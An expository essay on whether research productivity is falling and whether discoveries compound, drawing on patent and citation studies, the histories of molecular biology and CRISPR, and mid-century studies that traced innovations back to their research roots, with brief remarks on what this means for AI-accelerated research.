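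These estimates assume that λ is 1. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, if crowding wastes some of the effort, it explains part of the decline and leaves less for fishing out to explain. With λ at 0.75, the economy-wide figures imply a β of about 2.4, and with λ at 0.5 they imply about 1.8. In every case β is at least three times λ, so the condition for acceleration fails by a wide margin for the economy as a whole, though it would hold easily for chips.

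Other methods give less pessimistic estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of this research, describes two analyses that pooled many earlier estimates. One found that returns to the stock of ideas diminish only weakly, which suggests a φ not far below 1 and so a small β. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which suggests a λ well below 1. With β and λ both small, it is hard to tell which is larger. The survey also warns that results depend on the choice of data, such as whether economists measure research output by patents or by productivity growth.

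### More patents per dollar

Bloom and colleagues inferred the output of ideas from growth rather than counting ideas, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and research productivity would appear to fall even though the research had gone well.

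In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore split the question in two. They used census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021 to measure how many patents companies got for their research spending and how much growth accompanied those patents.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research went up. Asterisk reports that the increase was about 50% since 1977 in an earlier version of the paper, and that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, so this measure identifies inventions that others seem to have built on. Earlier economists had found that patents per dollar fell. Fort and colleagues found the same fall among listed companies, but it disappeared when they included unlisted companies as well.

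Extra research spending also became more effective. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 10% more on research typically got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 4.7% more. These figures are correlations, but a growing shortage of ideas should have lowered them.

In the second step, companies whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken over four decades. Growth slowed for other reasons, which the data don't identify. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas, which would weaken compounding.

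In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. A company's research raised its own output by more than it used to, but rivals' research had also become more effective and made existing innovations obsolete sooner. Ando and colleagues concluded that this faster obsolescence reduces what research contributes to productivity growth. The economy can therefore gain little from plentiful ideas if many of them mainly replace one another.

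People disagree partly because they mean different things by "harder". If a fixed group of researchers gets 100 patents every year, they add 10% to a stock of 1,000 patents but only 1% to a stock of 10,000. Each patent takes the same work, but percentage growth has fallen tenfold. In the equation, this means φ is 0 and β is 1. If patents per dollar rise, φ is above 0 and β is below 1, but constant percentage growth could still require ever more research.

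If patents are a fair measure of ideas, a β of 3 is much too high. That assumption is very doubtful, because companies keep many inventions secret and may have started to patent smaller ones. The steady link between patents and growth makes the second problem less serious. A β below 1 does not settle whether discovery accelerates, because λ may also be well below 1.

### Longer training and larger teams

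In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) discusses this as a possible cause of falling research productivity, one that concerns researchers rather than the supply of ideas. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Narrow specialists then need more colleagues, because no one person knows everything a project requires.

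Bloom and colleagues report Jones's finding that inventors were getting older when they got their first patent and that research teams were growing. Both trends fit the argument that research gets harder as knowledge grows. But teams might also grow because equipment costs more or travel gets easier, and Fort and colleagues note that Jones did not connect age and team size to economic growth in the data.

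Longer training alone can't explain declines as large as those in the table. A scientist who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of forty working years, or an eighth. Specialisation could slow research far more, especially if it stops people from noticing that an idea from one field would solve a problem in another. But insights sometimes reduce how much scientists have to learn, as chemistry did when it replaced the alchemists' long lists of facts.

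The burden of knowledge matters for AI because it comes from the limit on how much one person can learn in a lifetime. An AI system can be expert in many fields at once, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, and a copy of it needs no training of its own. If the burden accounts for much of the measured β, then β could be considerably lower for AI researchers. But if research has become harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI systems face the same difficulty as people. Bloom and colleagues' figures don't separate these two causes.

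### Disruptive papers and missing references

Other evidence comes from citations. In a much-discussed 2023 paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured whether papers and patents were "disruptive". A disruptive paper replaces earlier work, so later authors cite it without also citing the papers it built on.

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper or its references. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues counted citations from the first five years after publication and found that average scores had fallen over several decades.

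If a database lists no references for a paper, later authors can't appear to cite its sources, so the paper gets the maximum disruption score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports a check of 100 such papers and 100 such patents against the original documents, which showed that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references that the databases had missed. Without these perfect scores, the decline in disruptiveness vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

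*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding. Its statistical model adjusts separately for works without references, by 0.69 points for papers and 0.54 for patents. A decline remains after this adjustment. In 1969, for instance, the average paper scored 0.013 points lower than at the start of the series in the 1940s. A difference this size across so many papers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of a missing reference list. The size of the original decline is therefore doubtful, even if its direction is right.

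The score is also a poor guide to importance. The newsletter AI Snake Oil points out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't count as disruptive, and that changes in citation habits alone could lower the scores. *December 2022 Updates* (Clancy, 2022) stresses that even in the original figures, the number of highly disruptive papers did not fall. It did not rise either, although science had far more resources.

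This evidence does little to show whether discoveries lead to others. If later authors cite both a new paper and the work it builds on, knowledge is accumulating, and a cascade of discoveries would produce much the same citation pattern. A low score would count against compounding only if major insights usually made earlier work irrelevant.

Surveys of experts avoid the problems with citations. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. According to AI Snake Oil, the scientists rated the later discoveries about as highly as the earlier ones. The number of researchers had grown enormously, so the ratings fit Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that the pace has held up only because effort has risen. But scientists may underrate recent work, because its consequences take decades to appear.

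### New fields in place of old ones

Most of the case studies follow one technology at a time, so they may miss the main way progress happens. An OECD chapter describes the objection that people invented cars instead of breeding ever faster horses. Improvements to any one technology may get harder to find while new technologies more than make up for it.

In principle, research can get harder within every field without getting harder overall. Suppose that each researcher makes 8 discoveries in a field's first decade, 4 in its second and 2 in its third. If a new field opens every decade and everyone moves into it, output stays at 8 discoveries per researcher per decade, even though productivity within each field halves every decade. If a new field opens only every third decade, the average is about 4.7, but it still doesn't fall over time. A lasting decline would require new fields to become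 rarer or to start out less productive.

Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and that figure includes the growth that came from new fields such as semiconductors. New fields may have softened the decline, but on this measure they did not fully make up for falling productivity in old ones.

Patents give the objection more support. According to Fort and colleagues, manufacturers produced 73% of breakthrough patents in the 1970s. By the 2010s they produced 12%, while companies in information, management and professional services produced 66%. Some of this shift may reflect manufacturers that closed their factories but kept their laboratories. Still, the shift suggests that inventors do move on a large scale, and breakthroughs per dollar held up as they moved.

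Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that their economy-wide figures could show a steep decline in research productivity even if opening new fields were no harder than before. Suppose 10 people once worked on opening new fields and 10 on improving old ones, and the numbers are now 10 and 450. Total research effort has grown 23-fold, and almost all of it now goes to old fields, where progress gets harder, while the 10 pioneers may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they see no reason why the number of people opening new fields would stay fixed as the population grows.

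The argument that ideas are getting harder to find assumes that research goes where it is most useful. But funders and companies might favour established fields because the results are easier to predict. In that case, moving researchers or AI systems into new fields would raise research productivity even if ideas stayed just as hard to find. Testing this would require separate figures for research that opens new fields and research that improves existing ones, but the national accounts behind the 41-fold decline in research productivity combine the two.

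## How past discoveries opened new fields

Molecular biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR are two well-documented cases of research opening a new field. Both started with work that had no obvious use, and both led to medicines. Sometimes researchers lacked only an idea, but at other times they still lacked an instrument, a material or the results of a trial, and a good idea would have achieved little without it.

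### From X-rays to recombinant DNA

X-ray crystallography began in 1912, when Max von Laue and two colleagues in Munich passed X-rays through a crystal and recorded a pattern of spots. Within about a year, William Bragg and his son Lawrence had used such patterns to work out the arrangement of atoms in table salt. Physicists had known about X-rays since 1895, and crystals were easy to get, so the main thing missing before 1912 was the idea for the experiment.

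Proteins took longer because their crystals collapse as they dry. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) got a clear pattern from the protein pepsin by keeping the crystal wet. Max Perutz started work in 1937 on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, but did not have its structure until 1959. He needed a new way to interpret the patterns, which he found in 1953, and electronic computers to do the calculations.

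In the 1930s and 1940s, some physicists moved into genetics. Max Delbrück, who had trained in quantum physics, joined a geneticist and a radiation physicist in writing a 1935 paper that estimated the size of a gene from the effects of X-rays. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) made this work famous and helped draw other physicists, including Francis Crick, into biology. By then Delbrück was studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Phages multiply in under an hour, so an experiment took a day instead of the weeks needed with fruit flies.

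Nobody yet knew what genes were made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group in New York reported that DNA could pass a trait from one bacterium to another, but many biologists thought DNA was too simple to carry heredity and suspected that some protein had remained in the samples. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase persuaded most of them in 1952 by labelling phages with radioactive atoms and showing that the DNA entered the bacteria while most of the protein stayed outside. Scientists had been able to get such atoms easily since 1946, when a reactor at Oak Ridge, a successor to Fermi's pile, began supplying them.

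James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA in early 1953. They relied on X-ray photographs that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling had taken the year before, using unusually well-preserved DNA supplied by a Swiss chemist. They also used Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA's four building blocks come in two pairs, with equal amounts of each partner. These materials and measurements had taken years to produce, and Watson and Crick found the structure within weeks of Watson seeing the best photograph.

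The double helix suggested how genes copy themselves, but it gave biologists no way to change them. They needed an enzyme (a protein that drives a chemical reaction) to cut DNA at specific places, and they found one through unrelated research on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In 1952 and 1953, Salvador Luria and others noticed that phages grown in one strain of bacteria often failed to grow in another. Werner Arber proposed in the 1960s that bacteria defend themselves by cutting up foreign DNA. In 1970 Hamilton Smith isolated a restriction enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs.

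Progress then became much faster. In 1972 Paul Berg's group joined DNA from two viruses, making recombinant DNA. That November, at a conference in Hawaii, Herbert Boyer, who studied restriction enzymes, met Stanley Cohen, who studied plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA). By the end of 1973 they had put foreign genes into bacteria. Other researchers got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

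The longest wait after the double helix was the 17 years until Hamilton Smith's restriction enzyme. More people studying why some bacteria resist phages might have shortened it. More thought about DNA alone probably would not have helped much, because nobody could have designed such an enzyme at the time.

### From odd sequences to gene editing

CRISPR grew partly out of research on restriction enzymes. *The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016) describes how Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, Spain, joined a laboratory that studied a microbe from salt marshes. His supervisor had noticed that salt seemed to affect how restriction enzymes cut the microbe's DNA. Mojica examined the affected DNA and found a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals, separated by different sequences called spacers. A Japanese group had reported a similar pattern in the gut bacterium *E. coli*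 in 1987 but had given it little attention. Mojica reasoned that a pattern found in such distantly related microbes must do something important, and he spent the next decade studying it.

Eric Lander directed the Broad Institute, which was fighting over CRISPR patents. Vence, in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed*, reported that Lander's history of CRISPR did not disclose this interest, and MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) warned that readers might see his account as partial to one side. The publication dates are therefore more reliable evidence than Lander's judgments about who deserves credit.

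Mojica had searched databases for DNA that matched the spacers, without success. He tried again in August 2003, after the databases had grown. Of 4,500 spacers, 88 resembled known sequences, and two-thirds of these matched viruses or plasmids related to the microbe that carried the spacer. He concluded that microbes store pieces of DNA from past invaders to recognise those invaders later.

Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it in February 2005. Two French groups also reported that year that spacers came from outside the microbe. One group worked for the defence ministry, which wanted to trace plague bacteria in case Iraq used biological weapons. Three groups made the discovery at about the same time, which suggests that the main obstacle had been a shortage of DNA sequences to search.

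The next steps came faster, though each depended on something different:

| Published | Finding | What the step had needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Bacteria become immune to a virus by storing pieces of its DNA | A direct test of the idea |
| 2008 | CRISPR attacks DNA, so it might be useful for editing genes | A clever way to tell whether the target was DNA or its chemical relative, RNA |
| 2010 | The protein Cas9 cuts DNA at a precise point | A strain in which CRISPR worked slowly enough for researchers to see the cut pieces |
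| 2011 | Cas9 needs a second kind of RNA | New sequencing machines that could list all the RNA in a microbe |
| 2012 | Cas9 cuts a chosen DNA sequence in a test tube | Knowledge of all the necessary parts |
| 2013 | Cas9 edits genes in human cells | More than a year of adapting a bacterial system to human cells |

The 2007 result came from the food company Danisco. According to the Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline*, Danisco's scientists wanted to know how the bacteria used to make yogurt and cheese respond to phages, a common problem in yogurt production. Two groups reached the 2012 test-tube results separately, and specialists in restriction enzymes, microbes and RNA structure contributed to them.

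Researchers in another field, gene editing, already had a use for these results. In the 1990s, biologists had learned that editing a gene in a mammal's cells works far better if they first cut the DNA where they want the edit. They had built proteins to make these cuts, but each new target required a new protein. With CRISPR, they could keep the same protein and change only a short piece of RNA. Lander reports that within about a year of the 2013 papers, researchers had used CRISPR to edit yeast, worms, flies, zebrafish, mice and monkeys.

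Medical use took another decade. Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the United States followed in December. It treats sickle cell disease by reactivating a form of haemoglobin that people make mostly before birth. Researchers knew which gene to edit because of genetic studies from 2008 that were unrelated to CRISPR. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

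It took 36 years to get from the first report of CRISPR to an approved therapy: about 16 until Mojica found the matches, another 9 until the test-tube results, and another 11 until approval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites the 25 years before 2012 as a delay that AI could shorten. Better reasoning alone would have helped little in the early years, because the databases contained too few viral sequences. But very few people were working on CRISPR then, and a larger effort could have sequenced more viruses. Much of the last 11 years went into experiments on cells and trials with patients.

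Later therapies may take less time to develop. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed and produced for him in about six months.

### The invention of a method of inventing

CRISPR had so many uses because it was a general tool. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described this kind of discovery when he called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but weak lines. Crossing two of these lines can give unusually vigorous plants. George Shull described the method in 1908, and about ten years later Donald Jones made the seed cheap enough for farmers by combining four lines instead of two.

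No single corn hybrid grows well everywhere, so breeders had to repeat the procedure for each region. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 10% to 90% in about four years in the late 1930s. In Alabama, hybrids did not become common until the late 1940s, partly because seed producers started with the largest and most profitable markets.

A new crop variety bred for Iowa helps farmers there, but a better breeding method makes every later variety easier to produce. Suppose a budget pays for 100 research projects a year. A discovery that makes one project unnecessary saves that project's cost once. A tool that cuts the cost of every project by a tenth lets the same budget pay for about 111 projects a year for as long as the tool is useful.

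However, a general tool doesn't by itself make progress self-sustaining. American corn yields stayed at around 26 bushels an acre for some seventy years before hybrids spread, and exceeded 160 by 2009, with help from fertiliser and machinery. Hybrid breeding gave breeders many improvements to find, but each further percentage gain took more and more work, as the steep fall in the productivity of corn research after 1969 shows.

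Progress lasts longer if tools lead to more tools. Restriction enzymes made it possible to copy pieces of DNA in bacteria, which helped scientists sequence DNA. Sequencing filled the databases in which Mojica found his matches, and his discovery led to a better tool for cutting DNA. Discoveries compounded over several decades in this case, but one successful series of tools can't show how often such series continue.

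### Why useful knowledge began to sustain itself

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has asked why technological progress became continuous only in the last two or three centuries. Earlier societies produced major inventions, including printing and the windmill, but the improvements that followed usually petered out.

Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People who have only a recipe can improve it by trial and error, but they can't easily tell which changes are promising or where else the principle applies. For example, Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food in sealed, heated containers in 1810, about half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. Canners had to guess how long to heat each food, and batches often spoiled. In the 1890s, bacteriological research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave them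 reliable times and temperatures.

In eighteenth-century Europe, practical know-how and scientific understanding increasingly supported each other, a change Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. Sadi Carnot's questions about steam engines, for instance, led him to lay the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, which later helped engineers design better engines.

Easier access to knowledge was central to this change. People could learn what others knew from encyclopedias with diagrams and indexes, scientific journals, public lectures and letters carried by better postal services. Manufacturers also met scientists in groups such as the Lunar Society of Birmingham. This could raise the multiplication factor, k, even if the discoveries were no better than before, because people can build on a discovery only if they hear of it.

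In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker applies the account of Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, to AI and argues that more capable AI won't be enough to make faster discovery compound. Scientists would also need open data, reasons to share failures and surprises, and better connections with the people who use their results. The history of CRISPR partly supports this argument, since Mojica relied on shared databases to make his discovery, and slow journals delayed its publication.

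Mokyr's account is hard to test because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Other historians give more weight to coal, high British wages or overseas trade. Several famous early inventions, such as the spinning jenny, owed almost nothing to science. The account therefore explains why progress continued in the nineteenth century more convincingly than why it started.

### Counting the discoveries behind an innovation

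Historians can choose examples that suit their argument, so in the 1960s American government agencies tried a more systematic approach. They selected a set of innovations and traced each one back to the research behind it.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 weapons and other military systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and traced what was new to research "events", each a new idea and the first work to test it. They documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science.

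The study also found that more than 80% of the events were useful in more than one weapon system. This supports the claim that one advance often makes several others possible. But no single event or small group of events explained much of the improvement in any system. Even the transistor would have achieved little in a missile's computer if the other components had remained bulky and unreliable. This fits Hanson's view that most of the value comes from many small innovations.

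Project Hindsight also offers early evidence that progress gets harder. It took five to seven events to produce a markedly better howitzer, and about 50 to improve the Minuteman missile by a roughly comparable amount. The study concluded that more sophisticated systems take more new knowledge to improve. The comparison is rough because it counts every event equally and the weapons are very different.

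A year earlier, the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about basic research. It traced the history of five innovations: the birth control pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). About 70% of the events that led to them were "nonmission" research, which scientists had done without a particular application in mind. Another 20% were research for a specific purpose, and 10% were development. All five innovations originated in nonmission research.

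The usual explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies looked back over different periods. Project Hindsight mostly counted work done after 1945, with some science from as early as 1935, while TRACES went back to the nineteenth century. Hindsight's own data showed that basic research with no assigned problem could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon. A missile might depend on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but Hindsight would not count them.

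The period explains only part of the difference. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were nonmission research, and about 49 of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation. A 20-year limit would leave about 21 nonmission events, about 12 of the 20 events with a specific purpose, and at most 10 development events. Nonmission research would still make up about half of the total, far more than Hindsight's 9%.

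The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Hindsight studied improvements to existing types of weapon, while TRACES studied inventions that were new at the time. Engineers can often improve a missile with established science, but nobody could have developed the contraceptive pill without knowledge of hormones. The studies also defined their categories differently. TRACES could count a physicist's measurements of a magnetic material as nonmission research if the motive was curiosity, while Hindsight could count similar measurements as technology if they served a design.

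Each agency also reached a conclusion that suited it. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending improved weapons, and the National Science Foundation mainly funded basic research. Both sets of figures could still be accurate, but the people who chose the cases and classified the events had a lot of discretion.

In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to make the selection less arbitrary for heart and lung medicine. They had specialists vote on the ten most important clinical advances of the previous thirty years, which included open-heart surgery. With consultants' help, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge these advances had required and chose 529 key articles. Of these articles, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

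Open-heart surgery depended on many earlier discoveries and inventions. Surgeons needed anaesthetics, knowledge of blood groups, antibiotics, ways to measure the heart's function, and a machine to replace the heart and lungs during an operation. They also needed heparin to stop blood from clotting in the machine. A medical student had discovered heparin by accident in 1916 while looking for substances that make blood clot. John Gibbon first operated successfully with a heart-lung machine in 1953.

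The 41% figure is uncertain. Jonathan Grant and colleagues concluded in 2003 that other researchers could not reliably repeat the method behind it. When Grant's team used citations to study advances in the care of newborn babies, they classified only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic. The tracing studies are good evidence that important innovations usually draw on many earlier discoveries, but they don't reliably show what share of those discoveries came from basic research.

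### Discoveries that led nowhere, or waited

In 1865 Gregor Mendel reported from experiments on peas that parents pass on traits in separate units, and that the traits appear in their descendants in predictable ratios. A local scientific society in Brno published his paper in 1866 and sent its journal to more than a hundred institutions, but hardly anyone built on it until 1900, when three botanists announced similar results and drew attention to his paper. Within three years, biologists had connected Mendel's units with chromosomes, and in 1913 Alfred Sturtevant published the first map of genes along a chromosome.

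Between 1866, when Mendel published his paper on heredity, and 1900, when botanists rediscovered it, scientists described chromosomes and saw how cells divide them. This gave Mendel's units of heredity a plausible physical basis. How much follows from a discovery therefore depends on what else people know. Mendel's being first may also have made little difference to the pace of science, since botanists were reaching the same results anyway.

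Some promising ideas never produce useful results. Before CRISPR, researchers tried to edit mammalian genes with group II introns, pieces of bacterial RNA that can cut themselves out of a longer strand. Lander notes that these attempts failed, and that in September 2012 experts still doubted whether CRISPR would work in human cells. If it had failed, the previous 25 years of CRISPR research would have been just as careful, but few people outside microbiology would know about it.

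Historians mostly trace the chains of discovery that succeeded, which creates selection bias. Griliches recognised this problem in his own 1958 estimate that research on hybrid corn was returning at least 700% a year to society. He compared it to calculating the profit on a successful oil well without including the cost of the dry holes.

Suppose scientists carry out 1,000 projects with no application in mind, and 10 of them lead to new medicines. If every new medicine depends on one of these projects, a study that traces medicines back to earlier research will find basic research behind 100% of them, even though only 1% of the projects led to a medicine. The figure would still be 100% if 500 projects had succeeded, so this kind of study can't show how often basic research leads to new medicines.

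Hindsight bias is a separate problem. Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* describes three experiments in which people who had learned an event's outcome saw it as relatively inevitable. Someone who knows about gene editing may likewise think its potential should have been obvious in 1987, when the Japanese group had only an unexplained pattern in the DNA of one bacterium.

To estimate k, researchers would have to choose discoveries without regard to which ones later mattered. They could, for example, take a random sample of the biology papers published in 1987 and follow what came of each, including those that led to nothing.

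## Links between fields in papers and patents

Case histories over-represent discoveries that succeeded. Databases of papers and patents partly avoid this bias because they also include millions of ordinary and forgotten works. Authors cite the earlier work they used, so researchers can trace links between fields by computer instead of choosing cases by hand.

A citation is an imperfect sign that one discovery helped another. Scientists sometimes cite a paper to please a reviewer, and they rarely cite knowledge that everyone takes for granted, such as calculus. Patents cite earlier work mainly to show what is legally new. Patent examiners add some of these citations, so an inventor may never have read a patent that the invention appears to build on.

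### How far patents are from science

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, the economist who wrote about the burden of knowledge, counted the citation steps between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers but cites a patent that does is two steps away.

Chains of citations linked 61% of the patents back to a paper, and 80% of the papers with at least one citation forward to a patent. These chains were usually two to four steps long. Patents and papers that were linked directly tended to have more influence within their own domains.

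Long chains of citations from patents to papers are weak evidence that an invention needed the science, because they are easy to find. If every patent cites ten others, going back three steps leads to up to 1,000 patents, and only one of them has to cite a paper to complete a chain. The figures show that science and technology are closely connected, but not how many of the inventions would have come later, or never, without the papers.

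### Patents upstream and downstream

In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr asked whether a burst of invention in one field leads to more invention in the fields that draw on it. They used 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. A field is upstream of the fields whose patents cite its patents.

From the citations made before 1995, they calculated how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field one year later, two years later, and so on up to ten. They then used these rates to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004:

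expected patents in a field = the sum, over all upstream fields and delays, of (citation rate at that delay) × (upstream patents that many years ago)

Suppose every 100 battery patents typically received 5 citations from car patents seven years later. If inventors applied for 2,000 battery patents in 1990, the formula would add 100 to the expected number of car patents in 1997. The main version leaves out citations within a field, since a field can keep growing for reasons unrelated to its earlier inventions.

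Two of the 36 fields, coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, illustrate the pattern. They had similar rates of patenting from 1975 to 1984. About a quarter of the nuclear field's citations to other fields went to electrical measurement, while a similar share of those from coatings went to a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Patenting then grew much faster in the chemicals than in electrical measurement. In the ten years after 1995, coatings patents grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray patents.

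Across all 36 fields, the predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting, partly because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field only with its own usual level and removed changes common to all fields, the share fell to 14%. In that comparison, a 10% rise in expected patents went with a rise of about 8.5% in actual patents. Among 353 narrower classes of technology, the rise was only 3% to 4%.

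These percentages help show whether discovery sustains itself. If patents rise by 10% in every upstream field, they then rise by 8.5% downstream, and by 7.2% in the fields that draw on those, so the burst fades. If the first downstream rise were more than 10%, the burst would grow. The margin of error around 8.5% runs from about 5% to 12%, so the result for the 36 fields is compatible with both fading and growth. The narrower classes suggest that bursts fade quickly, but small classes have noisier counts, which can make a link look weaker than it is. The calculation also leaves out research effort, and some fields may have patented more simply because companies hired more researchers.

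A boom could also raise patenting in related fields without any of them helping the others. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues made a second set of predictions from downstream fields, which might create demand for an invention. The upstream predictions did better, as they should if knowledge flows from one field to the next. But the result depends on keeping at least some computing and communications fields in the data. The predictions cover the years of the internet boom, so they may reflect one unusually fertile group of technologies more than invention in general. Natural experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect.

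Most of the links were between closely related fields. When technology was divided into six broad categories, 81% of the patents citing an invention after one year came from the invention's own category, and after ten years 75% still did. Patenting in a field followed patenting in its ten most important upstream classes, but the connection weakened beyond those. The pattern of links was very stable from one decade to the next. A sudden advance in one field would therefore probably help a few fields a good deal and most others very little, at least at first.

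### Unusual pairs of journals

In Weitzman's model, every new idea combines two older ones, but databases don't record which ideas an author combined. Researchers usually infer the combinations from the reference list. If a paper cites two journals that hardly anyone cites together, it probably combines ideas from separate bodies of work.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this method to 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. In one of their examples, authors in 1980 often cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia*, a general science journal, but seldom with *Life Sciences*.

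Popular journals are often cited together by chance. To allow for this, the team shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number that each paper made and received the same. They scored each pair of journals by comparing its real count with the shuffled counts. A pair that appears 60 times in reality but 100 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10, scores (60 − 100)/10, or −4. *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, and *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

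A paper with ten references contains 45 pairs, so each paper has a whole range of scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was overall. They counted it as containing unusual pairings if roughly a tenth or more of its pairs scored below zero. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. For papers published between 1990 and 2000, the results were:

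| Overall, compared with the median paper | Unusual pairings | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The papers most likely to become hits combined mostly conventional pairings with some unusual ones. The pattern held in other decades and when the team examined 243 fields one by one. But only 6.7% of papers were like this, and they made up about 12% of the hits. Conventional papers without unusual pairings made up about half.

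Nearly all the papers were conventional in absolute terms. Fewer than 4% had a median score below zero, so the study provides little evidence about research made up mainly of unusual combinations. Combining disciplines is also often routine. In the 1990s, only 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than expected by chance.

About 50% of papers with three or more authors included unusual pairings, compared with 36% of single-author papers. The burden of knowledge would lead one to expect this difference.

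### Surprises from outsiders

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured how novel a combination was by how hard it was to predict, using about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model learned from past work which combinations to expect the following year. It rated a combination as likely if its parts were close together in earlier research and widely used. The model was right more than 95% of the time when distinguishing published combinations of keywords from random ones.

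The two researchers calculated surprise separately for a paper's keywords, which describe its content, and for the journals it cites, which indicate the fields it draws on. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those citing the most surprising journals were four times as likely. When both were very surprising, nearly half the papers were hits.

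This may be compatible with the finding that the best papers are mostly conventional, because the two measures differ. Shi and Evans's model multiplies the contributions of all the parts of a paper, so a single keyword from a distant field can make an otherwise ordinary paper very surprising. A mostly conventional paper with a few odd pairings could therefore score highly on both measures.

A paper can also be surprising in one way but not in another. One of the fifteen most cited papers ever published describes a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. The journals it cited were more surprising than those of 97% of papers, because it drew on both computing and biology, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15%. The paper contributed a tool that many biologists could use rather than a surprising biological discovery.

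Shi and Evans also looked for the sources of surprising papers by comparing scientists with unusual careers, teams with unusual mixtures of backgrounds, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish for readers in a field far from their own. Expeditions had the strongest link with success. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The physicists who moved into genetics in the 1930s made this kind of expedition. Among patents, surprising combinations doubled the chance of a hit, but expeditions made no significant difference, perhaps because inventors cross between fields all the time.

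Shi and Evans could study only published papers, and reviewers may be harder on outsiders, so the figure of 3.5 doesn't show that scientists improve their chances by working in someone else's field. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary projects lead to 800 published papers and 80 hits, while 1,000 expeditions lead to 100 published papers and 35 hits. Published expeditions are then 3.5 times as likely to be hits as published ordinary projects (35% against 10%), but only 3.5% of all expeditions produce a hit, compared with 8% of all ordinary projects. Nobody knows the real numbers, because scientists seldom publish combinations that failed.

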